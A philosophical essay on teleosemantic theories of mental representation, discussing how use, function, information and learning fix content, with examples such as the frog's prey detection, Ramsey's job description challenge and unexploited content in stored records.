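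In 1986 Dretske suggested that a state has determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list of nearer signs, such as a magnetic pull or a dimming of the light, would then cover everything that triggers the state. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete once the animal dies and can learn no more. The suggestion would also deny determinate content to innate perception. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement, though he still held that only learning yields the sort of content that explains behaviour.

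### What does the frog's state represent?

Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades using the example of a frog. The frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and in its natural surroundings enough of these things are edible to keep it alive. It also snaps at an inedible pellet if an experimenter flicks one past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the state in the frog's visual system represents.

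For Millikan, the consumer of this state is the frog's prey-catching system, whose function is to provide food. The system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state represents frog food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. The state does not represent the light reaching the frog's eye, because light does not feed frogs. One might object that frogs needed that light to catch anything. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, answers that we should take the presence of the state for granted and ask what else the consumer needed to succeed.

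Karen Neander looks instead at how the state arises. In her view, a perceptual state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents, and the frog is right about the pellet. The frog can still make other mistakes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

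Light reaches the eye before the frog's brain responds to anything, so Neander also needs to explain why the state does not represent the light. She says the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round.

Her strongest argument against Millikan's theory comes from the science of vision. According to standard theories, the brain represents an object's visible features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the object is good to eat. Millikan's theory seems to imply that some perceptual states represent only the deeper property. Millikan replies that a state can represent something other than its cause. Nutritional value is invisible, so if perception could represent only its causes, a tortoise could never see that there was food in front of it.

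Paul Pietroski presses the objection to Millikan further with his story of the kimu, colour-blind creatures whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that they enjoy and that red things trigger. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents a place with fewer snorf. Yet these kimu would gladly approach a red flag even if snorf surrounded it, and they might not recognise a snorf. Pietroski thinks it obvious that they represent red, as Neander's theory implies.

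Papineau thinks the answer depends on how much else the kimu can do. If the state only sends them uphill, it is not so strange to say that it represents safety from the snorf. But if their vision also helped them find apples and avoid blood, its states would represent whatever conditions ensured success in all these activities, and one of them might well represent red. This seems to be the best reply to Pietroski. It also implies that a state with only one use may have rather coarse content.

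### How finely can use divide content?

Fodor argued that functions leave the content of the frog's state indeterminate. If small, dark, moving things in the pond are always flies, we could equally well describe the frog's visual system as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. Artiga finds two problems here and illustrates them with dragonflies. Certain neurons fire when a small target crosses a particular part of a dragonfly's view, and they steer the dragonfly towards the target. The first problem is that light, retinal activity and a mosquito all lie on the causal path to the firing, so the neurons could represent any of them. Looking at the consumer solves this, because only the mosquito feeds the dragonfly. The second problem is that the mosquito is an insect, nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. Each of these properties helps to explain why catching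 it did the dragonfly good, so we cannot tell from the consumer's success which of them the neurons represent.

Artiga's distinction also helps with hearts and kidneys. A parasite that lives in kidneys might have an internal state that makes it burrow into suitable animals. Every animal with kidneys has a heart, but the parasite's success depends on the kidneys, not the heart, so the state is about kidneys. Hutto and Myin's objection therefore fails when two conditions always occur together but only one benefits the consumer. It is much stronger when several properties of the same thing all contribute, as they do with the mosquito.

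Papineau tries to narrow down the content with the notion of a *specific function*, which he takes from Neander. A heart helps to deliver oxygen, but its specific function is to pump, and it has still done that if no oxygen arrives because the lungs have failed. If a frog catches an insect and cannot digest it, the fault lies with its stomach and not with its prey-catching system. The specific function of that system is to catch flying insects, so its signals represent flying insects and not nutrients or reproductive success. This excludes the later effects of a catch from the content. But catching an insect is also catching something nutritious, and it is not clear why only the first description should give the function.

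Other philosophers have tried to combine the properties or find something that unites them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped to cause the selection, while Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why these properties so often go together. The proposals disagree about the content even when they agree that the frog is wrong about the pellet:

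| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is snapping at an inedible pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect | Yes |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | A fly | Yes |

Bergman suggests that we accept the indeterminacy, which he compares to vagueness, and argues that it need not spread to human beliefs. The indeterminacy is easy to accept for the frog, at least, because nothing it does distinguishes insects from food. If content comes from use, we should not expect it to be more precise than the use. But vagueness does not account for the disagreement in the table between Neander and Millikan, who give opposite answers about whether the frog has made a mistake.

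### Must the state also carry information?

We often explain an action's success by saying that it was based on a true belief or an accurate perception. Nicholas Shea argues in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) that a theory of content should make sense of such explanations, and that teleosemantics cannot do so for simple organisms. If the content of a frog's state is just the condition under which snapping succeeds, then "it succeeded because its state was true" means little more than "it succeeded because the conditions for success were in place". Shea therefore proposes an *input condition*, which requires a simple representation to also carry correlational information about what it represents.

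In his later work, Shea defines this kind of information very loosely. A state p carries correlational information about a condition q when

P(q | p) ≠ P(q)

so that the state makes the condition either more or less likely. The memory cell that is right 90% of the time easily qualifies. So would Papineau's nervous vervets. If an eagle is overhead in one minute out of a thousand, and one eagle alarm in fifty is genuine, an alarm raises the probability of an eagle from 0.001 to 0.02.

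Only odd cases fail the input condition. One would be a snail with an internal trigger that makes it withdraw into its shell at random moments. Occasionally a bird is passing when it withdraws, so snails with the trigger survive slightly more often than snails without it. If we looked only at when withdrawing helps the snail survive, we would have to say that the trigger represents a bird and is occasionally right. That seems absurd because the trigger has nothing to do with birds, and the input condition rules it out.

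Millikan replies that we can explain success by truth without mentioning information. She agrees that we need some kind of natural information to explain the input to simple representational systems, but she thinks correlational information is the wrong kind. She replaces it with "locally recurrent natural information", which depends, roughly, on regularities that persist for a reason in the animal's surroundings and may not hold elsewhere.

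She seems to be right about the bees. When a follower flies 100 metres at 30° and finds nectar, the bee succeeds because the nectar is where the dance indicated. The same rule explains the success of bees that follow different dances. The explanation is not empty, since a follower can also find nectar by accident after a false dance. But it leaves open why the dances match the nectar's location so often, and to explain that we have to look at the dancer.

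Millikan also relies on producers when she answers another objection. A frog would not have benefited from catching an infected fly, or from catching a healthy one with a hungry crow nearby. Critics conclude that on her theory the frog's state must represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. She replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of matching such a condition only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, which it is not. The reply is plausible, but it uses facts about how the state arises to limit what the state can mean. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that looking closely at the consumer is enough.

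### Shea's later theory

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) builds both input and output into his theory from the start, beginning with what a system achieves. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. It is *stabilised* if the system produces it now because it was beneficial in the past, whether through natural selection, through learning, or by helping the individual survive. Shea calls a robust outcome a *task function* if it has been stabilised or a designer intended it.

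Shea then looks inside the system for the relations that explain how it performs these functions. Some internal states correlate with conditions in the world. Others are related to one another in ways that mirror relations between things outside, as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground. He calls this *structural correspondence*. One of his case studies is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, where individual cells fire when the rat is at particular places. If the connections between these cells mirror the distances between the places, and the rat relies on them to choose a route, then the correspondence helps to explain how the rat gets to its food. The mirroring does not give the connections content if nothing in the rat uses them.

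On this theory, a state's content is the condition whose correlation or correspondence with the state explains the system's success. When the state is accurate, the system can rely on it to achieve the outcome, and when it is inaccurate, the error explains why the system failed. Pohl and colleagues imagine a brain area that merely picks up activity from its neighbour. Its activity correlates with an apple's ripeness, but it would not represent ripeness, because the correlation plays no part in explaining what the person does with the apple.

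Unlike Millikan, Shea does not need to divide a system neatly into producers and consumers. This helps with vertebrate brains, which are so interconnected that some philosophers doubt whether a sender-receiver model fits them. However, a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light already counts as minimally robust on Shea's theory, and some critics think his requirements are too weak. His theory may also face the problem of the infected fly, since it determines content in much the same way as Millikan's and Papineau's do.

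### Does content need a history?

All these theories appeal to the past, and the standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. The copy talks and acts just as he would, and his friends cannot tell the difference. But it has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so its parts have no functions of the historical kind. If content depends on such functions, Swampman has no beliefs and perceives nothing.

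Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion and say that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. A good theory can overturn an intuition, as happened with the belief that whales were fish. Papineau instead offers teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is in the actual world, like the chemists' discovery of what water is. On his view, an imaginary Swampman is no more a counterexample than imaginary water with a different chemical formula, but a real Swampman would show that the theory is false.

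Why should history be part of what representation *is*, if a brain's present workings are enough to explain its present successes? Papineau compares brains with watches. We could leave design out of the definition of a watch and count anything portable that keeps time. But we would gain nothing, because every actual watch has a designer, and nobody could work out what its parts do without considering what they are for. This is a good reason to study the history of representational systems but a weaker reason to think that content depends on that history, as Papineau partly admits when he calls one of his points heuristic rather than principled.

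Some philosophers still base content on function but don't require the function to come from the past. Bence Nanay, for example, says that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states could have content from the start. Shea's theory falls in between, because it also counts learning and survival within a single lifetime. On his theory, Swampman's first sight of an oncoming bus would represent nothing, but if he jumped clear and lived, the states that guided him might soon begin to represent buses.

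## What counts as use, and who is the user?

Just by repeating her phrase, the traveller uses her memory trace as a record of sounds, much as a tape recorder uses its tape. A theory that derives content from use therefore has to specify which kind of use counts, or it will imply that every tape recorder has representations of its own.

One way to distinguish kinds of use is to ask what must match for the process to succeed. Suppose a tape holds an announcement that the last ferry leaves at six. Playback succeeds when the sound produced matches the sound recorded. If the company moves the sailing to seven, the recorder still works just as well, so its use of the tape doesn't connect the recorded pattern to ferries.

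In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and starts the furnace. Starting the furnace helps only if the room is cold, so success depends on the strip's bend matching the room's temperature. A candle under the strip will keep the furnace off in a freezing room. But the strip can produce only one response. The traveller's trace would work the same way if a friend had taught her, without saying why, to run to the quay whenever a dockhand shouted those sounds. She would catch the ferry, but she couldn't use the trace to work out whether she had time for dinner.

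A route map can guide many journeys, including some that nobody has made before, because its distances and turnings correspond to those on the ground. A premise in an inference is more flexible still, since its effects depend on what else the reasoner believes and wants. A traveller who thinks the last ferry leaves at six will run to the quay if she wants to get home, but look for a hotel if she would rather be stranded. Some philosophers reserve "belief" for states that combine with others in this way.

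Ward (2026) makes flexibility a test for *directive* states, which specify what a system is to do rather than describe how things are. Under this test, a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. An intention to keep warm would pass because a person can light a fire or put on a coat, but a thermostat's closed switch would fail because it can only start the furnace.

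### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey thinks representation requires much more than what a thermostat does. His *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) argues that philosophers have worked so hard on what gives a state its content that they have neglected what makes it function as a representation. He calls the demand to explain this function the *job description challenge*. Biologists who posited genes specified what genes do, and others could then look for the chemistry that does it. But the ordinary job of a representation is to inform someone or to stand for something, and it isn't obvious what physical process would count as doing that.

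In the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey tests a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell. On this definition, X designates Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey objects that a beer he drinks does not designate his earlier meal, even though his digestion takes the beer as input and what it then does often depends on what he has already eaten.

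Requiring X to carry information about Y would exclude the beer, which normally carries none about an earlier meal, but it would not exclude the firing pin of a gun, an example of Ramsey's that Akagi recounts in *Representation Re-construed*. The trigger reliably moves the pin, so the pin's position carries information about the trigger, and the pin then makes the gun fire. Ramsey considers it absurd to say that the pin represents the trigger. Yet he thinks neuroscientists apply the same standard, which he calls the *receptor* notion, when they say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges. The cells respond reliably to a stimulus and affect what happens next. In his view, that makes them relays, or "causal mediators", not representations.

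Scientists might reply that "representation" is their own technical term. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend its liberal use, arguing that many candidates must stay open because nobody yet knows which properties will help to explain cognition. Ramsey's book contains an answer to such defences. He imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose author uses the word for viruses and bacteria, which explain the illnesses without representing anything.

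Ramsey thinks most theories based on receptors might still work if scientists stopped describing the receptors as representations. He is more favourable to classical computational theories, in which the mind solves problems by running an internal model, because the parts of a model stand in for the parts of whatever it models, and that is recognisably what a representation does.

### Rupert's reply

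Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, defends the view that detectors represent and argues that Ramsey's reasoning proves too much. Ramsey points out that reliable causal links occur throughout nature, including in guns and thermostats, so a state that has only such links does nothing distinctively representational. The same reasoning would imply that molecular biology has no distinctive subject matter, because the electrostatic forces that help to explain how cells transcribe DNA also occur throughout nature. Nobody accepts that conclusion, since common ingredients can do a special job in the right structure.

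Rupert sets three conditions for a detector to be a mental representation. The detector must belong to a cognitive architecture, an organised set of components whose interaction explains intelligent behaviour. It must help to guide that behaviour partly because of what it tracks. And its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as *backpropagation*, a procedure that adjusts the connections in a neural network to reduce its errors. A firing pin fails the first condition because it does not belong to a cognitive architecture.

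The edge-detecting cells are a much better example of use. Their activity is one step in a long process that builds a visual model of, say, a table. A person can then put a coffee cup on the table or push the table against the door to keep intruders out. The cells contribute to both actions by tracking edges, and neither action is a fixed response to an edge.

Rupert also explains how a detector can be wrong. Suppose one unit in a woman's brain responds to her acquaintance John. It leads her to say "Hi, John" when he walks in, and to give him what he asked to borrow last time. One day it responds to a stranger called Tom, and she greets him as John. We could avoid calling this a mistake by saying the unit represents "John or Tom". Rupert compares that to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the data already collected so closely that it predicts new data badly.

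The example of the table seems a good answer to the charge that a receptor can only trigger a response. But it relies heavily on the system around the cell, and Ramsey could say that a relay in a complicated machine is still a relay. Rupert's third condition is harder to defend. Engineers also use backpropagation to train networks that forecast the weather, and it would be odd if a detector's status depended on whether backpropagation or natural selection had tuned it. Rupert accepts a related risk, that the best models of intelligent behaviour might use only processes common throughout nature, in which case human minds would seem to contain no mental representations.

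Akagi's simpler solution, in *Representation Re-construed*, is that scientists apply the receptor notion only to systems they construe as organisms, which is why they never apply it to guns. This explains how scientists talk, but not what a receptor in an organism does that a firing pin doesn't.

### How quickly can the system get at the information?

A system may have to do a lot of work to extract stored information before acting on it. Kirsh (1990) proposes in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that information is explicit to the extent that the system can extract it quickly. He contrasts this *process* view with a *structural* view, on which information is explicit if some part of the stored structure stands for it, as a written sentence does.

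The number 1,048,576, which in binary is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, shows how the two views differ. Neither the decimal nor the binary numeral has a part that stands for "power of two", but someone who reads binary can see at a glance that the number is a power of two, while most people who read only the decimal numeral would have to calculate. On the process view, the binary numeral makes this fact explicit and the decimal one does not, whereas on a strict structural view neither does.

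Speed also comes in degrees. Suppose a telephone directory lists a million people in alphabetical order. A reader can find someone's number by opening the list in the middle, discarding the half that doesn't contain the name, and repeating, which takes at most about twenty steps. But a reader who wants to know whose number is on a scrap of paper has to check about half a million entries on average. The same entries contain both answers, but one is far more explicit than the other. Many cases fall in between, so there is no natural point at which merely stored information becomes available.

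*Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that treats explicitness as a continuous dimension but keeps a structural requirement. Neuroscientists often just draw a line. According to Baker and colleagues, they tend to call information explicit if one more plausible stage of neural processing could read it out. This convention is sensible because an animal escaping a predator has little time to calculate. But if content required explicit information, either content would come in degrees or its existence would depend on where we draw the line. Fast access also doesn't amount to use, since a directory can be well organised even if nobody opens it.

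### Use by whom?

Use, like explicitness, depends on who is trying to extract the information. The philosopher Charles Peirce held that representation always involves a sign, its object and an interpreter. Ramsey takes from this the idea that being a representation means having a certain job, as being a doorstop does. In his example, a pile of driftwood on an uninhabited beach happens to form a map of the way to a lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map.

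If any outside observer could be the user, almost everything would represent something, including tree rings, which foresters and climatologists read for different purposes.

The choice of user matters inside an organism too. Suppose a cook touches a pan, and one signal from her hand goes both to a reflex in her spinal cord and to the part of her brain that is planning breakfast. The reflex pulls her hand away, which helps only if the heat would damage her skin. Her decision to add the eggs succeeds only if the pan is hot enough to fry them. On a theory like Millikan's, where content depends on what the consumer needs to succeed, the signal could mean harmful heat for the reflex and frying heat for the planner. Frying heat is the more natural answer if we ask what the signal means to the cook herself, because she may not know about the reflex until her hand has moved.

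Even a claim that information is available needs to specify a user. Baker and colleagues observe that a brain area can't use a state in another area if that state can't affect it quickly enough, or at all. The systems that control the traveller's speech can use the trace long before those that plan her journey home, so it would be misleading to say simply that her brain does or does not use it.

### Does the user have to understand?

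Positing an inner user risks the well-known problem of the *homunculus*, a little person in the head. If a brain state informs its user in the way that a map informs a hiker, the user must be able to understand maps, and we then have to explain that understanding too. Ramsey accepts that cognitive scientists need an account of use "where the user isn't a full-blown mind".

The deflationary answer is that the user doesn't have to understand anything. Ramsey illustrates this with two driverless cars that have to get round a walled S-shaped bend. The first has a rod sticking out towards the wall. When the wall pushes the rod in, the steering wheel turns the opposite way. The second has a rudder that moves along a groove inside the car, and the front wheels turn with it. The groove has the same shape as the bend, so the car follows the road. Ramsey classes the rod as a mere receptor, but he thinks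 the groove works as a map even though nothing in the car understands it, because its correspondence to the road explains how the car gets round.

The contrast may not be as deep as Ramsey believes. The groove pushes the rudder as mechanically as the wall pushes the rod. Either device can also send a car the wrong way, the groove if the car is on a different road and the rod if a stray branch hits it. But the second car does resolve the worry about the homunculus, because the match between groove and road explains the car's success even though nothing in the car reads the groove.

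### Content as a gloss

If the user doesn't understand its signals, we can't learn from it which description of their content is right. Nothing inside the frog determines whether its state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Egan concludes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that the scientist chooses the description. She is a realist about vehicles, but she thinks content depends partly on what we are trying to explain.

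Her simplest example is a device that adds. Two of its physical states together cause a third. One mapping, the *realization function*, groups the physical states into symbols s₁, s₂ and s₃. A second, the *interpretation function* f<sub>I</sub>, assigns a number to each symbol. The device computes addition if the mappings can be chosen so that, whatever the inputs,

f<sub>I</sub>(s₃) = f<sub>I</sub>(s₁) + f<sub>I</sub>(s₂)

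For example, when the device is in the states that stand for 2 and 3, it goes into the state that stands for 5. This explains how it adds, whether its owner is counting apples or votes.

Egan thinks that theories of vision work in a similar way. The theory proper specifies the mathematical function that the visual system computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and how its states vary with the surroundings. That is enough to explain why an animal usually succeeds and sometimes fails. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly adds what Egan calls an "intentional gloss". The gloss connects the mathematics to seeing, the ability we wanted to explain. It also helps scientists follow what the system is doing, and it can stand in for a theory they have not yet worked out.

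On this view, the dispute about the frog is partly a difference of interests. Someone who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably say that the state represents a fly. Someone who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". The system's use of the state rules out many of the contents scientists might assign to it, but doesn't select one. For example, they could say that a state represents the Dow Jones index of share prices only if it tracked those prices, and they would also have to explain how the system uses the state in exercising the ability in question.

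Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, treats explanatory purposes differently. Ward lists her among the philosophers who hold that a state is a representation if and only if it plays a particular functional role in its system. Her review with Baker and colleagues lets researchers choose a notion of representation, and a description of the animal's task, to suit their project. Together, these positions suggest that our purposes determine which role we look for, but not whether a given state plays it. An experiment could show, for instance, whether a certain state in a rat's brain makes it turn left. On Egan's account, even if we knew all about the frog's states and what they do, no experiment could decide between "fly" and "small dark moving thing".

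Egan's account fits scientific practice well. But if content is a gloss, then whether the frog is *wrong* about a pellet depends on what we want to explain, although its failure to get a meal does not. The account also has trouble with the scientists' own purposes, which are mental states with content. If that content is a gloss as well, someone else must supply it, and we again seem to need an interpreter whose understanding has to be explained. The account is therefore more convincing for states of the visual system than for the thoughts of the people who study it.

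### Do theories of use presuppose content?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* raises a more general objection to theories that derive content from use. It asks how any physical system first came to have representations. It defines representations as states that are directed at something, that the system uses in a way that is sensitive to what they are about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

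The paper accepts that natural selection can operate without representations, but argues that teleosemantics needs selection to work on systems that already use content. On that theory, a state has content only if something downstream already uses the state to guide behaviour, and the paper counts this as using content. Any attempt to explain such a system's organisation in the same terms presupposes more of that organisation. The paper distinguishes this problem from the ordinary incompleteness of theories. Early geneticists could leave the chemistry of genes to others because they were using genes to explain something else, inheritance. Explaining the first representation by a system that already uses representations is more like explaining the first replicator by genetic replication.

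The charge is fair against loosely worded theories, because phrases such as "the system understands the sign" or "content-sensitive use" cannot help to explain content unless they are themselves explained in other terms. The best theories do explain them. In Dretske's example of the rat and the lamp, the brain state at first merely indicates something, and rewards then give it control over pressing. Neither step requires the rat to use content already. The paper objects that such learning presupposes a suitable "causal-functional architecture". It does, but that architecture need not be made up of representations. By the paper's own classification, this looks like ordinary dependence on something unexplained.

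The same reply works for evolution. Suppose a light-sensitive patch happened, for the first time, to make a worm turn away from shadows. The worm survived because predators often cast the shadows, but nothing in it was yet using a representation. Its descendants inherited the link between patch and muscle because the link had helped, and on a theory like Millikan's that history gives their states a function and a content. Using a representation and having one can therefore begin together.

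The paper replies that a physical description of the worms does not explain why any of their states *count* as representations. But teleosemantics offers an explanation by claiming that to represent something just is to have a function of the right kind. Hutto and Myin reject that claim, and they may be right, but being false would not make it circular.

The requirement that a state be wrong by the system's own standards is harder to meet. When a bee follows a false dance and finds no nectar, perhaps nothing in her registers that the dance was false. If content requires a system that can detect its own errors, a history of selection is not enough, and a theory of use has to explain how such a system arises. Dretske's rat comes closer to meeting this requirement, because presses that bring no food weaken the connection that produced them.

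## Can stored information have content while nothing uses it?

A hiker uses a topographical map to walk from village to village, but she has never understood the thin brown lines on it. A friend explains that each line joins points of equal height, and from then on she also uses the map to avoid steep climbs. The map has not changed, so it is natural to say that it showed the heights all along and that she has only now learned to read them.

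Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, use this kind of learning to argue against teleosemantics. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can learn to use information that its representations already held but that it previously had no way to use.
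2. This learning changes what the system does with a representation, and can leave the representation itself as it was.
3. What the system learns to read must therefore have been part of the representation's content before the learning.
4. According to teleosemantics, a representation has only the content that its use has given it.
5. So teleosemantics leaves out some of the content that representations have.

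They add that cognitive science needs unexploited content, so a theory without it cannot support cognitive scientists' explanations. The chapter appeared in an anthology that Graham Macdonald and Papineau edited, and a review of that anthology reports an evolutionary version of the argument. Natural selection can favour a brain state for carrying a useful content only if the state already carries that content, so selection cannot be the source of the content.

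The printed map is a poor test because surveyors drew the contours for people who could read them. The surveyors' purposes may have given the lines content even if the hiker's did not. We need to test the argument on information that is stored in one animal's head and has no other readers.

Imagine a vole whose brain stores the position of each landmark as two quantities, its distance in metres east and north of the burrow. The oak is at (30, 40) and the stream is at (60, 0). For months the vole uses these positions only for trips to and from the burrow, so it travels from oak to stream by way of home, which is 50 + 60 = 110 metres. Then its brain begins to subtract one position from the other, and the vole takes the direct path:

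√((60 − 30)² + (0 − 40)²) = √2500 = 50 metres

Teleosemantics can account for this. Earlier trips gave the positions of the oak and the stream their content, and the distance between the two follows from those positions. Similarly, someone who knows the ages of two sisters can work out which is older, even without having thought about it before.

Height is a harder case. Suppose the effort of the vole's first climb to each landmark also changed that landmark's cells, so that they fire faster the higher the landmark is. At first, nothing in the vole's brain responds to these differences in firing rate. Later the vole injures a leg, and its brain learns to use the rates to keep to low ground. No earlier use of the cells had anything to do with height, so if the rates represented height before the injury, something other than use gave them that content.

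Teleosemanticists will reject step 3. They can accept that the firing rates matched height before the injury, and that this match explains how the vole could learn to use them, but they hold that a match is not enough for content. According to the review, Cummins and colleagues reply that the match, whatever we call it, is what cognitive science relies on for its explanations. The reviewer asks how the match can explain anything in cases of misrepresentation.

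The vole shows why this question is hard. Suppose it first climbed one ridge with a strong wind behind it, so the cells for that ridge fire too slowly for its height. If the rates always represented height, they misrepresented the ridge's height even before the injury. But they exactly matched the effort of the climb. Anyone who holds that the rates represented height before anything used them has to explain why they were inaccurate records of height rather than accurate records of effort.

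### Can the form of a representation fix its content?

Cummins had already proposed that a representation's form determines what it represents, regardless of how anyone uses it (Simms 2004, *Form and Content in Mental Representation*). On this view, a representation can have unexploited content, as when a picture shows more than its owner notices. Cummins and colleagues suspect that philosophers have overlooked such content partly because they confuse representation with indication. A warning light only indicates that something is the case, whereas people can often learn to read more from a map's structure.

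The difficulty is that matching structures are very easy to find. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, calls the existence of some correspondence between representations and the world an "extremely undemanding condition". In his later book, he notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some mapping, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. Simms adds that resemblance is poorly suited to some jobs that mental representations do, such as keeping track of individuals, since a portrait of one identical twin resembles the other just as well. He concludes that probably only some mental representations resemble their objects.

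One possible compromise is that a structure has to be in use to be a representation, but once it is, its form fixes more content than the system uses. The hiker's map would then represent heights because she already uses it as a map for other purposes. The pebbles would not be a representation, because nobody uses them. The compromise helps less with the vole, because the firing rates match both height and effort, and the use that makes the cells a map of positions does not favour either interpretation.

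### Was the content only potential?

The simplest reply to Cummins is that before learning, the firing rates had the potential to represent height but did not yet represent it. Similarly, a stone is heavy before anyone uses it as a doorstop, and its weight explains why it makes a good one, but this does not show that it was already a doorstop.

Shea makes this reply more precise. He calls a correspondence between a relation V among internal vehicles and a relation H among things in the world *exploitable* when

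(i) the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and

(ii) H and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions.

An exploitable correspondence yields content only when it is *exploited*, meaning that it directly helps explain how the system performs those functions. If the system isn't yet sensitive to V but could readily become so, the correspondence is only *potentially* exploitable. Shea allows that such a correspondence may be valuable to an animal, but he does not base content on potential exploitability, which he notes comes in degrees.

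His examples show how much structure this excludes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can arrange the vervets' alarm calls in an order that matches these heights. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare one with another, so the order represents nothing. The relations between honeybee dances also represent nothing, although each dance has content. Similar dances correspond to similar directions, but a follower bases her flight on a single dance.

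Number words show how a correspondence can become exploitable. To a child who has not learned to count, "one", "two" and "three" are arbitrary sounds. Once she has memorised them in order, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and her brain has a relation it can use. On Shea's account, the order of the words begins to represent the order of the numbers only when she relies on it to do something, such as finding out whether there are enough plates.

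Shea also discusses Cummins's own example of a driverless car. Like Ramsey's second car, it steers by a slot shaped like its track, in this case cut in a card. As the car advances, cogs on its axle move a pin along the slot, so the pin keeps pace with the car's progress along the track. The car therefore exploits the match between distances on the card and distances on the ground. If a sensor instead constantly detected the car's position and set the pin accordingly, the card would match the track just as well, but Shea says the car would no longer be exploiting the correspondence. So on his theory the distances on the card would represent nothing, whereas on Cummins's they would represent what they did before.

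This seems a better account of the car than an appeal to form alone. It implies that two voles with identical cells could have representations with different contents, if one had learned to use the firing rates and the other had not. Teleosemanticists already accept that a state's content depends on more than its internal properties, so this implication is unlikely to trouble them.

### Is it enough that the system could use the information?

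A more generous theory would require only that the system be *able* to use the information. *Representation in large language models* includes this condition. In the paper's example, a person can exploit the information in a map of Toronto if he can navigate by it, but not if he can use the map only to soak up spilled milk.

The answer depends on what "able" means, which the paper doesn't specify. If it covers whatever a system could do after enough learning, a tree ring represents a dry year to anyone who might one day study trees. If it covers only what the system can do now, the hiker's map doesn't represent heights to her before her friend's lesson, because she can't yet use that information. The stricter reading therefore includes information that a system is ready to use but hasn't yet used. It excludes all unexploited content, which Cummins and colleagues define as content that the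 system currently cannot exploit.

The boundary between being able and unable to use information can be very sharp. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) describes ways of recoding a record that preserve every bit but make the result unreadable to any user who can inspect only a few parts of it at a time. A simple example works in the same way. Suppose a bit *h* records whether a place is high or low. We choose two more bits, *a* and *b*, by tossing a coin for each, and store *a*, *b* and

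c = h ⊕ a ⊕ b

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Anyone who reads all three stored bits can recover the height, because a ⊕ b ⊕ c = h. Anyone who reads only two learns nothing, because any two of them are statistically independent of *h*. If a brain mechanism could read two of the cells and then grew a connection to the third, the information would go from wholly unusable to perfectly usable, although the record had not changed. A usability theory implies that the record acquired its content at that moment. That is a coherent view, but it is no kinder to the intuition that the content was there all along.

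### Is a learning mechanism already a user?

Defenders of teleosemantics can also appeal to a consumer that existed before the learning. An animal's learning mechanisms evolved because they found useful patterns in whatever the brain had recorded. Perhaps such a mechanism is already a consumer of all those records, including the ones it has not yet used. Similarly, a records office keeps thousands of files because a few will matter one day, and a file nobody has opened is still one of its records.

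This reply works well for information that the brain has the function of storing. If voles evolved to record the positions of landmarks in case they needed them, a vole's record of a tree's position can have content before the vole returns to the tree. The reply works badly for the firing rates, which vary with height only as a side effect. A flexible learning mechanism could have used them as a guide to height, effort or anything else they correlate with. If being available to the mechanism were enough for content, the firing rates would represent all of these at once. The reply therefore needs another way to narrow down what the record is for, most obviously the process that produced it.

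### Rats that learned a maze without food

Latent learning, which does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it, is a real case to compare with the vole. In *Introduction and removal of reward, and maze performance in rats* (1930), the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik describe running hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points and counting their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved much less. A third group found food at the end only from day 11 onwards.

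Up to day 11, the third group did about as badly as the rats that never found food. On day 11 they still made roughly seven errors each, since they reached the food only at the end of the run. On day 12 their average fell to between two and three, about the same as the rats that had found food from the start. A single reward can hardly have taught them the whole maze, so they must have learned much of it during the days without food.

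Cummins and colleagues could say that the rats already had a representation of the maze, and that food gave them a reason to use it. That seems right, and it counts against any theory that gives a state content only while it guides behaviour. It is also a difficulty for Dretske's account, on which a state acquires its content when learning recruits it to cause movements, because before day 11 there was no food to drive that learning.

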